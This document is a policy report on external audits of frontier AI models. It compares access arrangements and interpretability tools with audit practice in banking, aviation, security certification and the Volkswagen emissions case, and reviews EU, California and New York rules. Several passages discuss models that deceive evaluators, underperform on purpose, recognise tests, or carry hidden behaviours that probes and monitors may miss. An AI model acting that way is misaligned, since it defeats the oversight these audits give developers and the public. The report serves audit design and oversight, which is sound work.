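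Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought this fell far short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved, and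 that it expects the relationships to deepen.

According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and Nightingale researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

### Equal access with internal evaluators

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) asks for access equivalent to an employee's. It argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from a rule requiring such access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

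Charnock, Williams and colleagues make a more detailed proposal, in which evaluators would have the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. They would also receive any other information they requested unless the developer gave them a specific reason for refusing. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

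Equal access gives an auditor a simple way to challenge a refusal. If the developer's own researchers can read activations when they assess a model's alignment, the developer would have to explain why the auditor can't. Unlike a list of tools, a requirement for equal access also wouldn't need rewriting as internal methods improve.

Parity with a developer's own teams doesn't give auditors the same access at every company. One developer may have an interpretability team with sparse autoencoders for every layer, while another may test its models only through text. An auditor with full parity at the second company could have no access to activations. A developer could also reduce the access it owes auditors by doing less interpretability work. Comparable audits would need both parity and a minimum level of access, such as activations at several depths, steering, and fine-tuning on the auditor's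 own data.

### Objections and replies

**Security.** Every evaluator with privileged access is another possible route for an attacker. In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues write that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters may learn how to bypass those filters. Evaluators could leak or misuse that knowledge.

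These are good reasons to keep the weights and the auditor's work on company machines, but weaker reasons to refuse all access to activations, which an auditor can read on site or through a limited interface. Judging by the table of data sizes, a developer could supply the data needed to train a probe while making a large model very slow to copy.

**Trade secrets.** An evaluator who works at several companies might carry ideas from one to another, even without taking any files. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. They argue that with strict enough rules, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a rival. These rules don't settle what evaluators may publish. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a developer can protect its secrets and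 still leave the public with little of the evidence.

Audits expose developers to legal and reputational risk, because auditors may discover misconduct and a court may order the release of the auditors' records. A US court, for example, ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While audits remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that developers largely have to accept the risk, since an audit that can't uncover wrongdoing provides little assurance. But they also mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before publication. Such a clause would undermine the audit, because readers would tend to see only the results that developers were willing to release.

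Assessments take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. The investigation at OpenAI grew from two planned days on site to six, and its AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person could reduce the work. For mechanistic audits, a common software interface would probably save more, because engineers would not have to build a new connection for each auditor. Building the first version would still take time, especially for developers with unusual architectures.

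An auditor inside a company still relies on its records, computers and often its tools. In the investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. An auditor also can't tell from activations alone whether they came from the deployed model. Fingerprints of the weights, repeated runs and the auditor's own tools would help, but the auditor would also need to inspect the developer's deployment systems to confirm that the fingerprinted weights are the ones in the product customers use.

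**Auditors need more than access.** Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reported. METR's experience supports this. It saw far more at Anthropic than it could publish, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain about them. The same problem would arise with activations. An auditor who may read every layer but has no tool qualified on that model can collect a lot of data without learning whether the model is hiding anything.

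## How other industries audit systems that are each built differently

Banks, aircraft makers and makers of secure computer chips build systems that differ from one company to the next, yet regulators audit them. In each industry, the regulator standardizes some parts of the audit and leaves others to the company. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to borrow from established industries, whose independent auditors draw heavily on non-public information. How much it can borrow depends on the conditions that make audits work in each industry, and audits in all three have failed at times.

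| System | What the regulator fixes | What the company designs | How the two are joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank risk models | The quantity to predict, the test and the pass marks | The model | Approval, then daily comparison with results |
| Aircraft | How safe each function has to be | The aircraft, and often the method of proof | An agreed plan for showing compliance |
| Security certification | Requirements for a type of product | The product and the claims about it | Evaluation by a licensed laboratory |

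### Banks: any model, one test

A bank has to hold capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to its risks. Supervisors allow some banks to calculate certain risks with their own models. A common measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio is expected to exceed only rarely. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is €10 million, the bank is expected to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

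The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of a rulebook by an international group of bank supervisors, leaves banks considerable freedom in how they calculate value at risk (VaR) but prescribes how they must test it. Over 250 trading days, the bank counts its "exceptions", the days on which it lost more than the model's VaR. It counts once using its actual losses and once using the losses it would have made if it had left the previous day's positions unchanged, and the higher count applies. A day with missing data is also an exception, so a bank can't improve its result by leaving out data.

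| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier applied to the modelled risk | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | None |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | Higher capital requirement |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | Higher capital requirement, or loss of permission to use the model |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. If exceptions are independent, an accurate model produces exactly k of them with probability

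P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The average is 2.5 exceptions, but an accurate model can have an unlucky year and a poor one a lucky year. The Committee's probabilities give these chances of landing in each zone:

| Share of days on which losses stay within the model's VaR | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Less than 0.1% |
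| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A single cut-off at five exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of inaccurate models with 97% coverage. A cut-off at seven would reject only 1.4% of the accurate models but accept 37.5% of the inaccurate ones. No cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Committee added a middle zone in which the supervisor asks the bank for more information before acting. A regulator that set a pass mark for probes would face the same trade-off and could also use a middle zone for borderline results.

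Banks must pass another test because a risk model is often a simpler version of the system that traders use to price their positions. For each trading desk, the bank compares the daily profits and losses that the two systems calculate. Over 250 days, the rank correlation between the two sets of figures must exceed 0.80, and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions must be below 0.09. A desk with a correlation below 0.70 or a gap above 0.12 must switch to the regulator's standard formula.

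The Basel rules require a desk's model to pass both this comparison and the comparison with losses. AI auditors have the same reason to require two tests of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because an SAE can reproduce a model's activations accurately and still miss a planted behaviour.

The comparison with banks fails because AI developers don't get results as reliably. A bank learns every evening how much it gained or lost, even if nobody suspects a problem with its risk model. An AI developer can count common faults across millions of conversations, but nobody tells it when an answer was secretly deceptive.

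Severe failures may also be too rare to test a developer's estimate by counting them. Suppose a developer estimates that its model will fail severely on one day in 10,000, but the true rate is one day in 1,000. The chance of a year of 250 days without a severe failure is 0.999²⁵⁰, or 78%, compared with 97.5% if the estimate were right. A year without one is therefore very weak evidence for the developer's estimate over a rate ten times higher.

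### The same portfolios for every bank

Backtesting compares each bank's model with that bank's own losses, so it doesn't show whether two banks would assign the same risk to the same investments. To find out, the European Banking Authority (EBA) gives every bank an identical set of imaginary investments. In the EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), 43 banks from 13 countries ran their models on 105 financial instruments, which the EBA had combined into 168 portfolios.

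The exercise has two stages. Banks first report what each instrument is worth on a set date, and supervisors question any price far from the others. The banks calculate risks only after this check. The first stage lets supervisors catch banks that have misread the instructions, because those banks' risk figures would otherwise seem to come from an unusual model.

The EBA measures disagreement with

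dispersion = (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁),

where a quarter of the banks report a figure below Q₁ and a quarter report one above Q₃. If these values are €86 million and €114 million, dispersion is 28/200, or 14%.

| Measure | What it estimates | Average dispersion | Q₃ divided by Q₁ at that dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | Ten-day loss with a 1% chance of something worse | 14% | 1.3 |
| Stressed VaR | The same, based on data from a period of crisis | 27% | 1.7 |
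| Incremental risk charge | One-year loss from defaults and downgrades, with a 0.1% chance of something worse | 43% | 2.5 |

The banks disagree most about the rarest losses, partly because the rules let them choose different crisis periods and ways to model defaults. Rarity also makes the estimates harder to check. The EBA says it can't examine the incremental risk charge as closely as VaR because of the charge's one-year horizon and 99.9% confidence level. A loss with a 0.1% chance per year occurs about once in a thousand years, so no bank can check its estimate against experience. Severe AI failures are more like these rare losses than like ordinary daily ones.

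Unclear instructions can produce as much disagreement as different models. The average dispersion in the prices of currency instruments fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA had clarified how banks should record one type of contract. Some banks still left accrued interest out of bond prices, contrary to the instructions. An exercise with AI models would need a similar first stage, in which every developer returns activations for a few simple texts and the auditor checks that the layers, text positions and number formats match.

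To isolate the effect of the banks' methods, the EBA also applied its own VaR formula to the daily profits and losses that some banks had calculated. Dispersion generally fell but didn't disappear. Standardizing the last step therefore removes only part of the difference between models.

When a bank's result lies far from the median, the European Banking Authority reports it to the bank's national supervisor, who asks for an explanation. In 2025, the supervisors could explain almost all the deviations. Asking for an explanation is sensible because the median isn't necessarily correct, and a bank could be an outlier because it included a risk that most banks overlooked.

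Planted behaviours are the nearest AI counterpart to these portfolios. They have the advantage that the auditor knows the right answer, but planting one means retraining the model under audit, whereas a bank can enter an imaginary bond into its model without altering the model. The portfolios also suit large banks better than small or specialized ones, and the EBA has had to add simpler instruments. A common set of planted behaviours could similarly suit a general chatbot but be nearly irrelevant to a model that only writes code.

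The EBA publishes its portfolios in advance, so every bank knows what it will be tested on. That is tolerable when supervisors can also inspect the model and compare its forecasts with real losses. An AI auditor without those checks would have a greater need to keep its test cases secret.

### Inspectors who check different models in the same way

When benchmarking identifies an odd result, inspectors have to find its cause. In 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB) began reviewing banks' internal models, most of which supervisors had already approved. Its aim was for models to give different results only when the underlying risks differed (ECB, 2021). The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks over more than four years.

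The ECB's inspectors used common data requests and inspection techniques without asking every bank to adopt the same model. They interpreted the rules using a common guide, and several layers of managers checked their reports for consistency. There were too many credit models to examine them all, so the ECB chose those that covered the most lending or seemed to perform worst.

The investigations produced more than 5,800 findings, about 30% of high severity. Of the 253 resulting supervisory decisions, 74% limited how a bank could use a model. The ECB estimated that these limits, together with model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the investigated models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets adjusted for risk, and they determine how much capital it needs. Supervisors had evidently let many weaknesses through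 in the earlier approvals, although the ECB attributes some findings to unclear rules and to differences in how national supervisors had interpreted them.

Inspectors found at least one severe problem with the estimates of how often borrowers default or how much the bank then loses in 96% of their investigations of models for loans to large companies and other banks. Such borrowers rarely default, so banks had few cases from which to estimate losses, and some used data that did not represent their own loans. Scarce data explains only part of this, because severe findings were also common for loans to households and small firms.

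The ECB noticed that its corrections depended on how much freedom the rules gave banks. Inspectors often told banks to document and justify their approach better where they could design their own, but were more likely to require a specific change where the rules prescribed a calculation. An AI regulator that prescribes only a procedure should expect many disputes over whether a developer or auditor has justified a choice, such as which layer to examine.

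### Limits on trust in a bank's model

A bank that designs its own risk model has a reason to prefer one that reports low risk. The best-known example is from January 2012, when a new value-at-risk model at JPMorgan Chase roughly halved the reported risk of the office that held a large portfolio of credit derivatives. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The bank's internal reviewers had approved the model, but its own inquiry found that staff had to copy data between spreadsheets by hand and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which lowered the reported risk.

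The Basel Committee limits the benefit of such optimism with an output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what the regulator's standard formulas would give:

required total = max(result with internal models, 0.725 × result with standard formulas).

Suppose the standard formulas give €100 billion. If the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion, but if they give €80 billion, it uses that figure. The European Union is phasing in the floor, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030, and some transitional exceptions last longer.

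The floor's drawback is that two banks whose models give €50 billion and €70 billion would both have to use €72.5 billion, even if one had safer assets. The floor also works only if the standard formula is a reasonable measure of risk, and AI auditing has no standard formula for the danger of a hidden behaviour. A regulator could still apply the principle by letting good evidence from a model's internals reduce other tests and restrictions only up to a limit, so that an unnoticed fault in a tool could not remove them all.

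US regulators propose to restrict internal models more sharply. The OCC, one of three federal agencies behind the March 2026 proposal, describes a single framework for the largest banks that would replace the present dual calculation (*Regulatory Capital*, 2026). The framework would end the use of internal models for credit and operational risk, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, and would not apply the output floor to market risk. Banks could still use models for market risk with a supervisor's approval if the models prove robust enough for each trading desk, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) explains. The rule was still not final on December 1, 2026, though the Federal Reserve expected to finish it shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

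Internal models would thus remain in use for market risk, where banks can test them against a new result every trading day. But European banks are moving away from them even there. The EBA cancelled the 2026 benchmarking of market-risk models because it expected most banks using them to switch to the standard calculation under the new rules.

The United States has also replaced SR 11-7, its general guidance from 2011 on checking bank models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on April 17, keeps the principle of "effective challenge", under which a model's reviewers need expertise, independence and enough influence to bring about changes. When it isn't practical to evaluate a model's theory, the guidance suggests other assessments, such as interpretability measures or comparison with other models.

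The banking guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, so it may not give mechanistic audits a place in banking. It is also not enforceable. Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

### Aircraft: common safety goals, different designs

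Many aviation rules specify the result an aircraft must achieve and leave the design to the manufacturer. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the structure of a large aircraft to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. Manufacturers can meet this requirement with aluminium or carbon fibre.

For onboard systems, the permitted chance of a failure depends on its consequences. FAA guidance interprets the rule for large aircraft roughly as follows:

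| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The manufacturer and the FAA agree early in the process how the manufacturer will show that it meets each requirement, whether by analysis, laboratory tests or flight tests. The FAA publishes methods it accepts, known as means of compliance, but a manufacturer may propose another. An AI regulator could likewise publish an accepted way to search for backdoors and let auditors use a different one if they first show that it works at least as well.

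When an aircraft design has a feature that the FAA did not foresee in its rules, the agency writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that feature on that type of aircraft. They are intended to provide the same level of safety as the existing rules, and the FAA normally publishes them for comment. In 2007 it issued special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787, because its battery rules dated from a time when aircraft used other battery chemistries. The conditions required, among other things, that the cells stay at safe temperatures and pressures and that no overheating become self-sustaining.

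In January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another overheated during a flight in Japan. The FAA grounded the aircraft. Boeing had estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but both incidents happened before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing's analysis had not accounted for the most severe effects of a short circuit inside a cell.

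Special conditions would suit AI models with unusual architectures, such as hybrid-attention models, which require changes to some existing tools. The regulator could keep the general requirement and add tests for the new component. But the FAA was able to list what to guard against because engineers knew how batteries overheat. Even then, Boeing greatly underestimated the likelihood of a rare failure. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a new architecture might hide a behaviour.

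The same problem limits the use of probability targets. An engineer can calculate the forces on a wing from established physics and then bend a real wing to check the result. If a system's parts fail independently, the engineer can measure how often each part fails and combine the rates. Two such sensors that each fail once in 10,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Auditors can't break a language model into parts with known failure rates, and the same training may have given two of its safeguards the same weakness.

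### How aviation qualifies a software tool

Aviation authorities accept software on evidence that the manufacturer developed and checked it with a rigour that matches how dangerous a failure would be. They do not assign it a failure rate, because software doesn't wear out. The standard DO-178C sets five levels, ranging from 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic to none for software that can't affect safety. At the highest levels, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement, then test whether those requirements account for all the code. They have to remove or justify any code that no requirement explains.

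Many of these checks rely on software tools, which may themselves have faults. A companion standard, DO-330, describes how to qualify them. A tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a check and nobody verifies its output in another way. The strictness depends on what a fault in the tool could do, as in this example for the most critical software:

| Possible fault in the tool | Qualification level (1 is strictest) | Comparable AI tool |
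|---|---|---|
| It puts an error into the aircraft's software | 1 | A program that edits a model's weights before release |
| It misses an error, and its result also justifies skipping a different check | 4 | A probe whose negative reading lets an auditor skip output tests |
| It misses an error | 5 | A probe that an auditor uses in addition to all the usual tests |

This is the most useful precedent for deciding how much proof an auditing tool needs. An auditor can accept a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that often fails if it is used only to find leads for further investigation, but needs much stronger proof that it works before treating a lack of findings as evidence of safety, because a fault in the SAE could then go unnoticed.

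Aviation also qualifies tools for each project separately. The manufacturer states how it will use the tool and shows that it works under those conditions. Another project can reuse the evidence if the tool, its settings and its intended use are similar enough. For mechanistic audits, the equivalent would be to reuse a probe's test results for an updated model only after checking that the update had not changed the probe's error rates.

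The precedent is a weaker guide to how to run the test. Engineers can check a tool that finds untested code by writing a short program with one untested line and seeing whether the tool reports it, because they know exactly what counts as a correct answer. A probe for deception has no equally exact definition of a correct answer, and deception planted for a test may differ from deception that arises naturally. An auditor also can't trace each weight in a neural network to a requirement and flag the rest, because developers don't write the weights and the same weight can contribute to many behaviours.

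### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorizes employees at some manufacturers to approve work on its behalf. Those employees know the design better than an outsider could, but they also depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers.

The 737 MAX shows how the arrangement can fail. Its larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in certain conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings activated it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

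The software did what its requirements specified, so the checks in DO-178C could not have prevented the accidents. The faults were in the requirements and the assumptions behind them. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about the system to assess it independently.

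Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct an unwanted activation. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. According to the NTSB, the pilots in the tests therefore did not face the several simultaneous alarms that the accident crews did. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

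AI developers can change a model after it has been assessed, as Boeing did with MCAS. Further training can leave a probe's ranking of texts almost intact while raising its rate of false alarms, as happened with Tsatsos's probes. An auditor therefore needs to learn of each change and decide whether it matters, rather than leave that to the developer. A test of a safeguard also has to reproduce the conditions under which people would rely on it. A monitor that catches an artificial example in an otherwise normal transcript may not help staff who are dealing with hundreds of other alerts.

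Mechanistic audits involve a similar kind of delegation, because the developer is often best placed to build the sparse autoencoders for its own model. The experience with MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, suggests that the outside auditor must still understand the model well enough to notice what the developer has left out.

### Security certificates and their small print

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. One document, the protection profile, describes what a type of product must do, which threats it must resist and what conditions it can rely on where it is used. Another, the security target, describes one product, including its exact version, the settings the evaluation covers and how the product meets each requirement. A licensed laboratory tests the product against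 its security target, and a national body issues the certificate.

Two firewalls with entirely different code can therefore meet the same profile. For some product types, experts from companies, laboratories and governments have also agreed on the tests that every laboratory must perform. An audit of AI models could similarly use a shared document that lists the behaviours to look for and the evidence required, and a separate document for each model that lists the layers, tools and test results.

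A manufacturer can also write a security target without a shared profile and choose which claims the laboratory will check. Two such certificates may have little in common. The standard's seven assurance levels don't make them comparable, because the levels describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the claims. A product with a high level and modest claims may be less secure than one with a lower level and ambitious claims. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose similarly describe how much confidence an audit supports, so readers would still need to know what the auditor had looked for.

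Microsoft's Windows 2000 shows how much a certificate's assumptions matter. In 2002 it received a certificate at the fourth level, which was high for a general-purpose operating system. The protection profile behind it assumed a well-managed, non-hostile group of users and covered only casual or accidental attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but a computer on the open internet did not meet the assumption about users.

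About 30 countries have agreed to recognize one another's certificates. Since its 2014 revision, the agreement has covered evaluations against jointly developed profiles. It generally covers other evaluations only up to the second assurance level. Governments were evidently more willing to trust a foreign laboratory when they had agreed on the requirements and tests beforehand. Regulators who hope to accept one another's AI audits would probably have to agree on requirements and tests first too.

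Updates cause difficulties here too, since each certificate applies to a particular version. The manufacturer can submit an analysis of how a small change affects security, but a larger change requires a new evaluation. To save work on smart cards, one laboratory evaluates the chip, and another reuses its results when evaluating the software that a card maker adds. An auditor could similarly examine a base model once and reuse some of the results for the products built on it. However, fine-tuning alters the base model itself, whereas adding software to a card doesn't change the chip.

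Even a thorough evaluation can miss a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University showed that certified chips from the company Infineon produced encryption keys so weak that an attacker could work out some of the secret keys from the public ones. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. Laboratories had examined the chips with access to confidential design information, yet the researchers found the flaw by studying large numbers of keys the chips had produced. Evaluators with access to the system's internals still needed to analyze its outputs, and the results from AuditBench suggest the same is true for language models.

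Security evaluators have an advantage over AI auditors because the manufacturer can say what each security function should do, and the laboratory can test whether it does. An AI developer may not know about a hidden behaviour in its model, so the behaviour would not appear among the developer's claims. An audit that only checked those claims would miss it, unless one of the claims was that the auditor's own search had found nothing.

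### Volkswagen and the car that recognized its test

Emissions tests for cars were once highly standardized. A car stood on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software kept the emission controls fully active during a test and weakened them on the road. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

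Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process. The equivalent for AI models is to compare their behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

Inspecting the cars' internals also worked, although it came later. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) describes a program that searched engine control software for code that could detect a test. It found suspicious code in many of the hundreds of versions it searched. One program could search them all because they ran on a family of control units from a single supplier, Bosch. Developers of leading AI models have no common supplier for their models' internals.

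Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the deception into the software on purpose, as explicit rules that investigators could read. Once investigators found the code, they could prove what the cars were doing. A language model, by contrast, can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, from cues that nobody has listed. An auditor who finds signs of this evaluation awareness in a model's activations still has to show that it changes the model's behavior.

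## What present rules ask for, and which parts of an audit could be common

The European Union, California and New York all regulate developers of the most capable AI models, but none requires evidence from a model's internals. The EU comes closest, because developers that sign its code of practice promise to give their evaluators access to activations and gradients, though only "as appropriate".

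| Rule or promise | Legal force | Outside assessment | Evidence from internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Not required | Not mentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with Article 55 | Required of signatories, with exceptions | Access "as appropriate" |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Developers disclose how they use it | Not mentioned |
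| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much as in California | Not mentioned |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An outside auditor checks the company's controls | Not among the reported steps |

### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

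The Article requires evaluations to follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Read literally, this could justify making every auditor use the same tools. But the EU had no list of such tools when the duty took effect in August 2025, and the Article doesn't specify whether the tools should examine outputs or internals. Until a European standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice instead.

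Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act, while others must prove compliance in their own way.

The Commission can enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, including by requesting access to a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 92 of the Act allows such access through software interfaces or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The Commission could plausibly use this power to ask for activations, but the power doesn't oblige a developer to examine them before being asked.

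### What the Code of Practice says about internals

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that deals with Article 55. Its Appendix 3 describes how signatories must evaluate their models before release.

Appendix 3.1 requires valid and reproducible evaluations. An evaluation is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Two auditors should therefore get consistent results on the same model, but the requirement doesn't make results comparable between developers. The glossary suggests reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" as one way to show validity, but reading these traces is still black-box testing.

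Under Appendix 3.2, signatories must reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately underperforming. The suggested techniques include fine-tuning and better prompts but not reading activations. A separate list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to detect whether it is being evaluated. Signatories therefore must consider evaluation awareness, but they can choose how to measure it. Appendix 3.3 adds tests of the model's safeguards, including tests against fine-tuning attacks.

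Appendix 3.4 of the code explicitly covers model internals. It requires evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and chains of thought. (Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token.) The teams must also have suitable information, computing power and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

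Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent outside evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve. A signatory can do without them if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. Because few people can audit internals, the second exception could be important. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* addresses what evaluators should have to know and how independent they should be, and the Commission has also held a workshop on these questions.

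How much an auditor gains from "as appropriate" depends on who chooses the evaluation methods, because the access has to be adequate for the planned evaluations. A developer can reasonably say that nobody needs activations if the plan consists of questions and answers, but refusing them is much harder to defend if the plan includes a search for evaluation awareness that the model doesn't express. The code makes signatories responsible for choosing suitable methods, so a developer can avoid the question of access to activations by planning only tests of outputs.

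After release, the promised access is narrower. Signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought. This requirement doesn't cover activations. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### What "state of the art" commits a developer to

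Signatories promise evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". The code defines "state-of-the-art" as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes "beyond best practice". A developer therefore can't defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors use the same one.

The code doesn't specify who decides where the forefront is. Its non-exhaustive list of evaluation methods includes benchmarks, adversarial testing and model organisms (models with planted behaviours), but not probes, sparse autoencoders or verbalizers.

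Whether developers should use such tools probably depends on what they are testing for. In AuditBench, the best methods for finding hidden behaviours used only text, so a developer could argue that the state of the art doesn't yet require reading internals for that purpose. That argument is weaker when testing for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't state, because Anthropic's activation verbalizer flagged it in many replies whose text gave no sign of it.

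Signatories may also use other methods if these achieve equal or better safety. That makes "state of the art" difficult to turn into a fixed list of tools, but gives developers a reason to follow the research. If better evaluation methods cast serious doubt on a developer's case that its model is acceptably safe, the developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office.

### California and New York

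California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to assess them. Before releasing a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though a company could comply by stating that none were.

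Two of the law's provisions could matter to mechanistic audits, though it doesn't mention activations or gradients. Companies must explain how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. If a standards body published a method for qualifying probes, large developers in California would have to explain how they had taken it into account. Companies must also report certain incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Evidence from the model's internals might help establish that the deception happened, but the law doesn't require companies to look for that evidence.

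As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as California's law. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, but neither law requires an outside audit.

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want to go further and make AI audits mandatory, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

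### The White House Accord and federal proposals

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as signatories. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) describe the Accord's main steps in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company promises "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. The Accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law.

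The audit therefore covers the company's controls. An auditor could review staff training, incident logs and approval procedures without running the model. If one of the controls were a probe that monitors activations, the auditor would also have to assess how well the probe works. Anthropic describes the pledge more broadly, as a promise to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", which could include people who test models.

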